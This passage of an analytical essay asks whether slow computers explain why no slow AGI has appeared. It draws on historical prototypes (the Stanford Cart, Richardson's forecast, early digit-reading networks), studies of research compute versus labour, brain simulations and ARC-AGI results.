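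The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the same limit for single programs in 1967. He argued that the part of a job that must run in sequence places "an upper limit on throughput", however fast the rest runs (quoted in *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, 2017). If 50 of 1,000 equally long trials must run one after another, extra machines can make the project at most 20 times as fast.

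Parallel machines can also shorten a single trial by dividing it among many processors, but Moravec had little success with this. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but the processors spent so much time passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the 20 MIPS of the workstation on his desk.

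Programs whose work is easier to split among processors gain much more speed. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took two weeks to train and would take less than two hours on Colossus, a later AI supercomputer. Much of the gain in such machines comes from using more chips. The objection therefore changes the feedback reply, which has to be about how soon a result arrives rather than the speed of any one processor. The objection has little force for the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers shared one machine and couldn't afford a thousand.

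### Small trials in place of large ones

Researchers can also test an idea on a small problem first. Suppose they have 1,000 ideas, and a full test of each takes five years on their computer. A small test takes a thousandth of that, just under two days, and rejects 95 percent of the bad ideas. If they spend a day thinking after every test, the small tests take about eight years, and full tests of the 50 or so surviving ideas take another 250 years. That is about twenty times faster than testing every idea in full, but still far too slow.

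The greater danger is that a small test leads researchers to reject a good idea. *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that past AI systems were too small for many potential improvements to work at all. If so, researchers could have had the right idea, tested it properly and dropped it because the system was too small, and their failure would have looked like a lack of ideas.

Moravec saw this problem in 1976. He objected that people could try only a few trivial things on a simulation of his proposed computer, and that these would be unrepresentative. He wanted to build a moderate-sized machine instead, which would still be a small trial but large enough for its mistakes to resemble those of the full-size computer.

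Small trials are most informative when researchers know how results change with size. Developers of language models train small models, measure how performance improves with size and extrapolate to larger ones. Sevilla and colleagues describe a 2020 paper on such trends as a recipe for using computation well, and add that a new analysis overturned it two years later. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that the trends belong to particular designs and training methods. They can help researchers plan a larger version of a design already known to be good, but they are a poor guide to a design that nobody has tried at a useful size. In the 1970s nobody had such trends for a system that was on the way to AGI, so researchers could not reliably tell a bad idea from a good one tested at too small a size.

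### Theory in place of trials

Good theory can replace trials. An engineer designing a bridge calculates the loads and builds it once, rather than building many bridges to see which ones stand. If somebody understood intelligence that well, a slow computer would be enough, because the first program or one of the first few would work. McCarthy would have liked this objection best.

In the formula, theory reduces the number of trials and usually adds thinking time to each. This trade makes sense when runs are slow. With five-year runs, 1,000 trials take more than 5,000 years, while 20 trials with 50 days of thought before each take 104 years. McCarthy's programmers made a similar trade in 1959 when they printed 1,000 numbers and studied them to avoid handing in another job. So researchers who work on theory may be doing the best they can with slow machines, but that doesn't mean theory was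 ever the quickest route.

Moravec compared working out a program by thought alone to designing an ideal aeroplane from first principles, which he called honourable but "a slow way to get the job done". His comparison doesn't rule out that thought can solve some problems, such as how to design a bridge.

The bridge engineer's theory also came from trials. People built bridges for thousands of years, and some fell down, before anyone could calculate the loads reliably. Modern processor designers get a new chip right in a few attempts only after testing it at length in simulation, and every simulation is a trial on a computer. AI had no comparable theory in the decades when people were asking why there was no slow AGI. McCarthy said in 1987 that its conceptual problems had not even been formulated.

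Readers of *10 quick takes about AGI* debated whether an extremely intelligent system could carry out a difficult engineering project at the first attempt. The author thought that some technologies probably require experiments at any level of intelligence, but that a better thinker would need many fewer. Another participant said that machine learning already reduces the number of experiments in drug research and materials science. Both points support the idea that fewer trials could be enough, but nobody in the exchange showed that one would be enough for a problem as poorly understood as intelligence.

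Somebody could have found the key idea by thought alone, as mathematicians and physicists have done for other problems. The feedback reply doesn't rule this out for AGI, but it does give a reason not to count on it.

### The claim that survives

The claim that nobody could find a program for AGI without fast trials is therefore false, or at least unproven. But slow computers still greatly delay the discovery if it takes many trials in sequence, each large enough to be informative, and if running each trial takes much longer than thinking about its results.

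This makes premise 4 doubtful. Anyone who thinks a slow AGI would have appeared by now has to assume that people could have found the right program with only a few trials, or with small ones. That may be true, and McCarthy's view of the computers of the 1970s more or less required it, but it is a claim about how people find programs, and universality does not support it.

In a forty-year career, a researcher with a PDP-10 could run about 5,100 trials of 44 hours each, with a day's thinking after every one, but only seven trials of five years each. Researchers could well have found a slow AGI in McCarthy's lifetime if it needed the short trials, but almost certainly not if it needed the long ones.

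## What slow prototypes and current AI research show about trial speed

Researchers have often built machines that were far too slow to be useful, so a defender of the feedback reply can't say that nobody builds slow versions. The defender only needs to show that slow versions are hard to improve, and that people rarely build one at all above some slowdown factor. Three slow prototypes and a change of hardware around 2010 give a rough idea of where those limits lie. In most of these cases, better data or new ideas arrived at about the same time as faster machines, so the progress wasn't due to speed alone.

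### A robot that moved four metres an hour

The Stanford Cart was a television camera on wheels that a computer drove by remote control. Moravec worked from 1973 to 1979 on a program to steer it around obstacles by sight, according to his account reproduced in *1981-3*, a web page about one of his later robots. The Cart rolled about a metre, stopped and took pictures from several camera positions. The program then worked out where the objects were, planned a path around them and moved the Cart another metre.

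Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), reports that the Cart completed several 20-metre indoor courses, swerving three or four times on each. Each course took about five hours. A person walks 20 metres in about 15 seconds, so the Cart was about 1,200 times slower. It spent nearly all of that time in pauses of 10 to 15 minutes while a KL-10 processed the pictures. Moravec called this slowness "excruciating" and wrote that he had already made many compromises to reduce it.

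On its one outdoor run, the Cart passed two obstacles and hit a third, partly because its computer was so slow that the shadows moved while it was working. The KL-10 ran at about 2.5 MIPS, according to *1960*, a page on the Cart from the same history site. A machine with 1,000 MIPS would have cut each pause to about two seconds, and the shadows would hardly have moved. But harsh sunlight also spoiled the pictures, and a faster computer would not have fixed that.

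The computer was only one reason the work took six years. Moravec described the Cart as the "poor relation" of a larger project at Stanford and wrote that no senior researcher was sufficiently committed to it. Several students had joined before him and soon left, discouraged by the lack of a plan or guidance. The Cart's vision also improved after a colleague built a device in 1977 that slid the camera sideways, so the camera could take several views while the Cart stood still.

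The Cart supports premise 4 for slowdown factors of around a thousand. A determined student built a slow version, and it worked well enough indoors for him to continue with a more capable robot. It provides little evidence about much larger factors. Moravec estimated a factor of 1.6 million for human eyesight on a PDP-10, and at that speed a single 20-metre course would have taken nine months. Even at five hours each, a thousand full runs would have taken seven months without a break, so he could not have tested the whole system nearly as often as a programmer tests an ordinary program.

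### A weather forecast by hand

In 1922 the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a weather forecast that he had calculated by hand. It was for a day in May 1910, so he had no deadline. He divided the air over central Europe into columns and layers, then used the laws of physics to calculate how the pressure and wind would change over six hours. By his own account, he needed about six weeks to draw up the computing forms and work through them for two columns of air, which made the calculation about 168 times slower than the weather. Richardson estimated that 64,000 people calculating together could keep up with the weather of the whole globe.

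He calculated that the pressure near Munich would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, far more than any storm could cause, but it hardly changed. The main fault was in his starting data. The wind and pressure measurements didn't quite match, and in his equations the mismatch set off large, fast waves that the real atmosphere did not contain. The Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer many decades later. After he smoothed the starting data, the predicted change was less than 1 hectopascal.

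A faster machine would have given Richardson the same wrong answer sooner, which supports McCarthy. But Richardson's book also lists several ways of smoothing the data, and he didn't repeat the forecast with any of them. If each attempt had taken a minute instead of weeks, he could have tried them all in an afternoon and found out whether any of them were good enough. They might not have been, since Lynch used a more modern filter.

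In 1950, Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann used the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to make the first successful computer weather forecasts. Each of the four forecasts covered 24 hours over North America and took about 24 hours to run, much of it spent handling punched cards. The three men had replaced Richardson's equations with a much simpler one that described a single level of the atmosphere and left out the fast waves. By then weather balloons were sending back regular measurements from high altitudes, and mathematicians had worked out how short the time steps in such a calculation need to be.

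The four forecasts together took about a million multiplications and divisions. At ten seconds each, one person with a desk calculator could have done a single forecast in about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. So somebody in 1922 who knew the method of 1950 and had the measurements could have made a slow version of a good forecast. This supports the missing-ideas conclusion better than the Cart does. Richardson's failure also shows how little people may learn from one slow trial. It left many meteorologists thinking the whole approach was impractical, although the laws he used were sound and later forecasters returned to equations much like his.

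### The digit readers of 1989

Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained neural networks to read handwritten zip codes. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes one with 2,578 independent parameters. Training it took about three days on a workstation, with 30 passes through a set of 9,840 handwritten and printed digits. The finished network then ran on a signal-processing chip in a PC, where it read 10 to 12 digits a second, including the time to take the pictures. At that speed, it could have read nearly three million digits in the three days it took to train.

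The network was therefore slow only for its designers, who had to wait about three days to learn whether a change had worked but still produced a useful machine. They don't say how many training runs they did, but there must have been several, because they had reduced this design from an earlier one with four times as many free parameters.

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a closely related network that the group had published in the same year. The original had about 9,760 parameters and had also taken three days to train. His laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster. The original images were lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection. He then added methods that had become standard since 1989 and counted the mistakes on 2,007 test digits. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the last column assumes that every pass through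 the data would have taken the 1989 workstation equally long:

| Change | Passes through the data | Mistakes | Training time in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 | 3 days |
| A different measure of error during training | 23 | 87 | 3 days |
| A newer way of adjusting the parameters | 23 | 72 | 3 days |
| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 8 days |
| Switching off random units during training, and using simpler units | 80 | 32 | 10 days |

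All of these changes would have run on the old workstation. Somebody who knew them in 1989 could have cut the network's mistakes by about 60 percent within a month, so the obstacle for this network was a lack of ideas, as McCarthy would have said. But Karpathy already knew which changes were likely to help. A researcher in 1989 would have had to test the bad ideas too. A hundred tests of three to ten days each would take about one to three years if each depended on the last. At the speed of Karpathy's laptop, all five runs in the table take about 14 minutes.

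He also measured the effect of more data. Training on 50,000 images instead of 7,291, without the newer methods, cut the error rate from 4.09 to 2.74 percent. Adding the newer methods cut it to 1.25 percent. More data would have helped in 1989, but it would also have required more computation. The run without the newer methods made 100 passes through the larger set, which would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months.

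Karpathy also tried a miniature transformer, which did worse than the 1989 design at a similar size. A researcher who had invented the transformer in 1989 and tested it on this problem would have had a good reason to abandon it. Karpathy noted that several other inventions since then matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that even with everything he knew, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

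### The move to graphics processors

LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in neural networks. The hardware changed quickly between 2009 and 2012, as researchers began to train networks on graphics processors, chips made to draw video-game images by doing many small calculations at once. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that such a chip could train large networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor with two cores. It cut the training time for a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. With another learning method, training was only 5 to 15 times faster.

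Comparisons like these depend on how well the program for the ordinary processor is written. In 2010 a group at Intel, which makes ordinary processors and had an interest in the result, tuned the code for both kinds of chip on 14 computing tasks and found the graphics chip only 2.5 times faster on average. That is a reason to treat 70 as a high figure. But how long researchers wait depends on the program they have, which may not be tuned.

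The best-known result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million parameters, later called AlexNet, to recognise objects in photographs. It won that year's ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips. It would have taken nearly two months at a tenth of the speed, and about a year at a seventieth.

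Speed was only part of the difference. ImageNet provided 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, far more than the digit readers had. The team also randomly switched off units during training and used simpler units that learned six times faster than the usual kind in a test on smaller pictures. The simpler units were a new idea, but they mainly helped by shortening trials, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from ideas and how much from speed.

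A slightly earlier result comes closer to isolating speed. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used a graphics chip to train large, plain networks with the standard method of the 1980s. They reached an error rate of 0.35 percent on a well-known set of handwritten digits, the best result yet reported. They did create extra training examples by deforming the images, but they needed the chip's speed to use them all. So at least one old method was better than it had looked on slow machines, and anyone who judged it by those earlier results would have looked for a new idea that this task didn't require.

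### What AI companies spend on experiments

AI companies' computers are enormously fast by the standards of 1976, but their experiments have also grown larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it, $500 million, went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based these figures on reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

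The other 90 percent included tests at various sizes and basic research, but also the production of artificial training data, which isn't experimentation. Still, the company seems to have spent far more on finding out what to do than on the final runs. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned what worked could copy the results for a fraction of the cost. The estimate covers one company in one year, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, another family of language models.

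These figures show that companies think experiments are worth paying for, but researchers might manage with fewer. A company may run a thousand experiments because compute is cheaper than paying staff to think for longer. Budgets have also grown since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

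### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They assumed that algorithms improve at a rate of

θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

where A is the quality of the existing algorithms, K is the compute used for research and L is the amount of work by researchers. The number θ sets the overall scale, φ determines whether improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ allows for effort wasted when many people work at the same time. F combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort.

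How F combines them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers help less and less, and progress eventually reaches a limit set by compute. If it is 0, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

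Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. The result was σ = 2.58. When pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.58 percent more compute per person. On this estimate, the two are easy to exchange.

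Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments have to become larger as the best models do, so it divides research compute by T, the compute used to train the company's models. This adds a term to the equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ was now −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

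The same purchases can lead to both answers, depending on what counts as a useful trial. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper while pay stays the same, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher. The first version gives σ = 2, because a tenfold change in relative price led to a change of 10<sup>2</sup> in compute per researcher. But suppose the company's best model also now takes 100 times as much compute. Each researcher can still run only as many full-sized experiments as before, and each experiment costs 10 times as much money. The second version gives σ = 0, because the higher price didn't reduce the number of experiments.

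Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent one dollar on it in 2024 for every three on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed. It also makes K always a third of T in the second equation, so the same figures appear on both sides and the close fit is not much evidence.

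Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI gives nine dollars for experiments and other research to every one for final training, probably because it counts exploratory training runs as research. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the ratio stayed constant over time, but it may well have changed. The estimates also vary with the data and prices used:

| Data | σ, counting compute | σ, counting experiments |
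|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That seems to overstate the similarity in the last row, where the first version gives a value below 1, although the margin of error includes 1. They also point out that if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' models should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it drastically. However, the first version uses better data.

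A high σ would favour McCarthy, since thought could then largely replace trials, while a σ near zero would favour Moravec. The study doesn't settle the matter, and it measures total compute, not how long researchers wait for each result. A company could have plenty of chips and still need months for a single run.

### The slow corporations

A forum post from 2025, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approaches the question with a thought experiment. It imagines three AI companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of time and staff:

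| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to leading companies that expanded rapidly | As good as the world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company where AI systems working 50 times faster than people do all the research. The post's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If the extra labour and time make that much difference, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the author's best guess is a factor of 20. Anyone who expects hardly any speed-up from AutomatedCorp would have to explain why SlowCorp's handicap matters so much more than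 AutomatedCorp's advantage.

Here the thinking speeds up while the total compute stays the same, which is the opposite of the situation in the 1970s. In the formula for development time, thinking 50 times faster makes a project 20 times faster only if thinking originally took about 32 times as long as running the trials. If each trial takes a day to run and a day to think about, the project becomes slightly less than twice as fast. AutomatedCorp could do better by choosing smaller experiments or needing fewer of them, and the argument about researchers replacing compute depends on this possibility.

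One critic answered that research might be limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the best models. According to the post, the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without labour becoming a strict limit, but the critic pointed out that the number of these large experiments has not grown similarly. The author replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. Training with a thousandth of the compute would give up about four years of algorithmic progress, which the author considered acceptable.

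The critic then asked whether anybody could have developed reasoning models through many experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Such models may be too weak to show that the methods work at all. Another commenter guessed that companies usually test new training methods on models within a factor of 100 of the final size, but admitted having no inside knowledge. The author objected that if discoveries never carried over to larger models, past progress in algorithms would be useless for future AI, yet companies still use transformers. This is a good reply to the claim that discoveries never carry over, but it leaves open how much larger a model can be before small experiments stop being informative.

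Another objection is that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and would not know how to use them. It couldn't finish a normal training run in a week. Today's research methods suit today's balance of people and chips, so a fairer version of SlowCorp would come from a world that had always had so few researchers and so much compute. The critic could not guess how well that company would do. This objection seems strong because the thought experiment relies on intuitions about SlowCorp, and those intuitions probably come from picturing present-day researchers in unworkable conditions.

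Other readers doubted that a huge staff would help much. One wrote that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Another suggested drawing the discoveries as a tree in which some depend on others. Many groups can work at once if the tree is wide, but they have to wait for each other if it is deep. Hanson asked a similar question in 1998 about how many steps AI requires, and nobody in the discussion had measurements to answer it.

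### How experiments limit AI research in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier study of compute and labour inconclusive. Their own paper asks when AI systems would make AI progress speed up continually without more people or chips. In their simplest calculation, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
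- The increase in research effort when AI systems become one unit more capable.
- The increase in capability when algorithms become more efficient, which they put at about 6.5.

The second number must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported that using its models made them about four times as productive after an increase of roughly 16 points on the index, or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

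Experiments affect the second number. If AI systems produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them, improving the AI further adds less to research. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration, but their calculation doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

They also discuss evidence that small experiments can be misleading. One study they cite found that better algorithms had improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 at the scale of the largest models. To illustrate an extreme case, they use the formula

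C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the training compute. With T = 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 changes nothing. With T = 1,000, that further improvement raises C a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Real algorithms are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. But if some behave partly like this, researchers with slow machines would miss good ideas even if they tested them correctly.

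Ideas found on fast machines can also make slow machines more useful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A computer several hundred times slower than the one that trained GPT-2 could therefore now do the same job in the same time. This would fit both McCarthy's view that old computers were fast enough for people who knew how to program them and Moravec's view that people needed faster ones to learn how.

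Two other recent models leave the role of experiments unsettled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, but warns that a shortage of that compute could hold back progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. Waiting for experiments would be part of that delay, but determining how large a part would still require measurements.

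AI research now uses some of the same chips for thinking as for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a company has to choose between more thought and more experiments in a way that Moravec and McCarthy did not. The most direct way to measure how much each contributes would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

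## What the absence of a slow system is evidence for

Nobody has measured how many trials AGI takes, so nobody can say for certain that a slow version would have appeared by now. Premise 4 may still be useful as a claim about what is probable. Finding no milk in the fridge is a good reason to think there is none in the house, but finding none in the bookcase is hardly a reason at all. Similarly, the absence of a slow AGI is evidence that AGI is impossible only to the extent that people should have expected to see a slow one if AGI were possible.

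Suppose an observer starts with even odds that AGI is possible, as if in one of 200 equally likely worlds, with AGI possible in 100 and impossible in the other 100. The worlds where AGI is impossible contain no slow AGI. If a slow AGI has a 95 percent chance of being absent even where AGI is possible, 95 of those worlds lack one too. An observer who sees no slow AGI is then in one of 195 worlds, and AGI is possible in 95 of them, or about 49 percent, barely down from 50. If the chance of absence is only 30 percent, the observer is in one of 130 worlds, and AGI is possible in 30 of them, or about 23 percent.

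In general, the new probability that AGI is possible is

p × a ÷ (p × a + 1 − p)

where p is the probability beforehand and a is the chance of seeing no slow AGI if AGI is possible. The table gives the result for three starting points:

| Chance of absence if AGI is possible | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.5% | 48.7% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
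| 1% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The impossibility conclusion needs something like the bottom row, where a slow AGI was almost certain to appear if it could.

McCarthy's 1987 estimate that human-level programs would take between 5 and 500 years helps show which row is realistic. By 2020, 33 of those years had passed. If every year in his range was equally likely, the chance of having no such program yet was 94 percent, and even odds that AI is possible fall to about 49 percent. The range could also mean that 5 to 50 years was as likely as 50 to 500. The chance of absence is then about 59 percent, and even odds fall to 37 percent. Both readings are fair, so the absence could be almost no evidence or moderate evidence against AI being possible.

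If AI is possible and each decade had a separate 5 percent chance of producing a slow system, the chance of six decades without one is about 74 percent. Six such decades would then lower a 50 percent probability that AI is possible to 42 percent. But if Moravec was right that researchers' computers hardly got faster from 1960 to 1990, those three decades should count as little more than one.

The absence of a slow AGI also counts against some kinds of possible AGI more than others. Suppose somebody gives a 50 percent probability to AGI being impossible, 25 percent to its being possible with a program that people could find using slow computers, and 25 percent to its being possible with a program that people could find only using fast ones. If the absence had a 30 percent chance in the second case and a 98 percent chance in the third, the probabilities become 61, 9 and 30 percent, so the second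 case loses the most. McCarthy could avoid this conclusion by saying that the ideas were simply very hard, as his 500 years suggest, but then he shouldn't have expected a slow AGI either.

### When people should expect a slow version

Four conditions make a slow version likely if AGI is possible:

- Somebody has a design that would work, or one close enough to repair.
- Computers have enough memory to hold the program.
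- People can afford the trials that the design still needs, in both time and money.
- Somebody is actually trying, and would recognise a slow success.

A slow version needs all four conditions, which makes the argument harder to use than it looks. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only 41 percent. There is then a 59 percent chance that no slow system exists, even if everyone who meets the conditions succeeds. Lowering that to 30 percent would require each condition to have about a 91 percent chance of holding. But the conditions are not independent, since a promising design attracts people, and people attract money for memory and trials. If all four always held or failed together, the chance that all four hold would be 80 percent.

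In 1976, the only condition that clearly held for AGI was that a few people were trying. By 2009, cheap graphics chips had made enough computing power affordable, by Moravec's estimate of what was needed, but there was still no design. A better test would be a project whose design comes from somewhere other than research on intelligence.

### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would be such a project. It means scanning a brain in enough detail to copy it into software that behaves as the original did. Nobody would have to understand how the brain produces intelligence, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. After the scan, the remaining work is mostly computing. Since computers get faster gradually, a slow copy should work before a full-speed one.

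Brain simulations did start out slower than real time. A simulation follows the equations of a model of the brain and need not copy any particular brain. The survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) includes a model of a cat's visual cortex with 1.6 billion neurons. It ran 643 times slower than real time if each neuron fired once a second on average, and slower still if they fired more often. In 2012, a network of 20 million neurons took just under 240 seconds on a German supercomputer to simulate each second of activity, and one of 64 million took just under 600 on a Japanese one. So premise 4 describes this field fairly well, because researchers were willing to use some of the world's largest computers for simulations that ran hundreds of times slower than real time.

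In November 2025 researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. According to GeekWire (2025), it took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second. It therefore ran slower than life, although UEC (2025), the Tokyo university of the study's two principal authors, describes watching the result as "like watching biology in real time". Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, and that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

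The simulated cortex is still not a slow version of a mouse brain, because it lacks plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections), neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed input from the senses. If a real mouse needs a week to learn a maze, simulating that week on Fugaku would take seven months, and the model would have learned nothing because its connections can't change. Arkhipov said all three additions would need much more data than anybody has. He thought a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the same computer, but warned that a model can run well and still be incomplete or wrong.

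A human-sized simulation followed within a year. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, but gives no slowdown factor. Its neurons are much simpler than the ones on Fugaku. Each adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and fires when the total is high enough.

Feng and colleagues based their simulated neurons and connections on brain scans that divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks. The amount of grey matter in a block determined how many neurons it got, and a second type of scan, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, determined how likely neurons in one block were to connect to those in another. The program drew the strengths and delays of the connections at random. To save memory, it can discard the connections and recreate them from the same random numbers whenever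 a neuron fires. In a test on under 1 percent of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 percent of the original.

Generating the connections from random numbers works only because the individual connections don't matter in this model. If a person's knowledge of French depends on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, then random numbers won't recreate it. Feng and colleagues also left out plasticity, because they thought there was too little biological evidence to model it reliably across a whole brain. They checked the output by comparing the firing patterns of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the model. That comparison might be useful for medicine, but it doesn't test whether the model can think.

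The computer may have been large enough. It sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 240 times Moravec's estimate for a person, and the part that Feng and colleagues used had roughly a hundred times the memory he allowed. His estimate was for a program that does the brain's job efficiently, so simulating every neuron may take more. Still, the lack of a scan is now a plainer obstacle to a slow emulation than memory or speed, because without the scan nobody has the design. The absence of an emulated person therefore provides almost no evidence about AGI.

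That would change if somebody recorded the strength of every connection in a mouse's brain and the properties of each cell, and a slow copy in an equally slow simulated world did nothing that a mouse does. One failure could come from a missing chemical or a bad model of the neuron. After many failures with steadily better scans, people would have to suspect that this kind of copying can't capture something about brains. This would be a much fairer use of the slow-version argument than any so far, though the failures would count against software copies of brains more directly than against other designs for AGI.

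### A costly success and a cheap one

For systems that learn from data, the nearest thing to a slow version appeared in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first test shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little special knowledge. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while OpenAI's language models had risen only from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024.

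ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) then reported results for a preview of o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7 percent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The larger run cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, whereas ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5. The estimate is based on the price of a related model, and ARC Prize has revised it twice.

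By 2026 a similar score cost less than a dollar. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes the figures for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic:

| Model and setting | Year | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, lowest effort | 2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
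| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 2026 | 92.5% | $2.33 |

The price of a score near 88 percent fell by a factor of about 6,800 in under two years. That overstates the progress, because the o3 run used 170 times as many attempts as the six-attempt run to gain its last 12 points. Opus 4.8 scored higher than the six-attempt run and was about 39 times cheaper. Prices also include any profit the company takes, and developers had years to practise on the public puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training set.

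The preview was also not for sale. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored only 41 percent at its low setting, The Decoder reported. So for a while this level of skill existed mainly as an expensive demonstration, as premise 4 predicts. Unlike the potential funders Moravec described in 1998, somebody with money expected a result and paid to show it.

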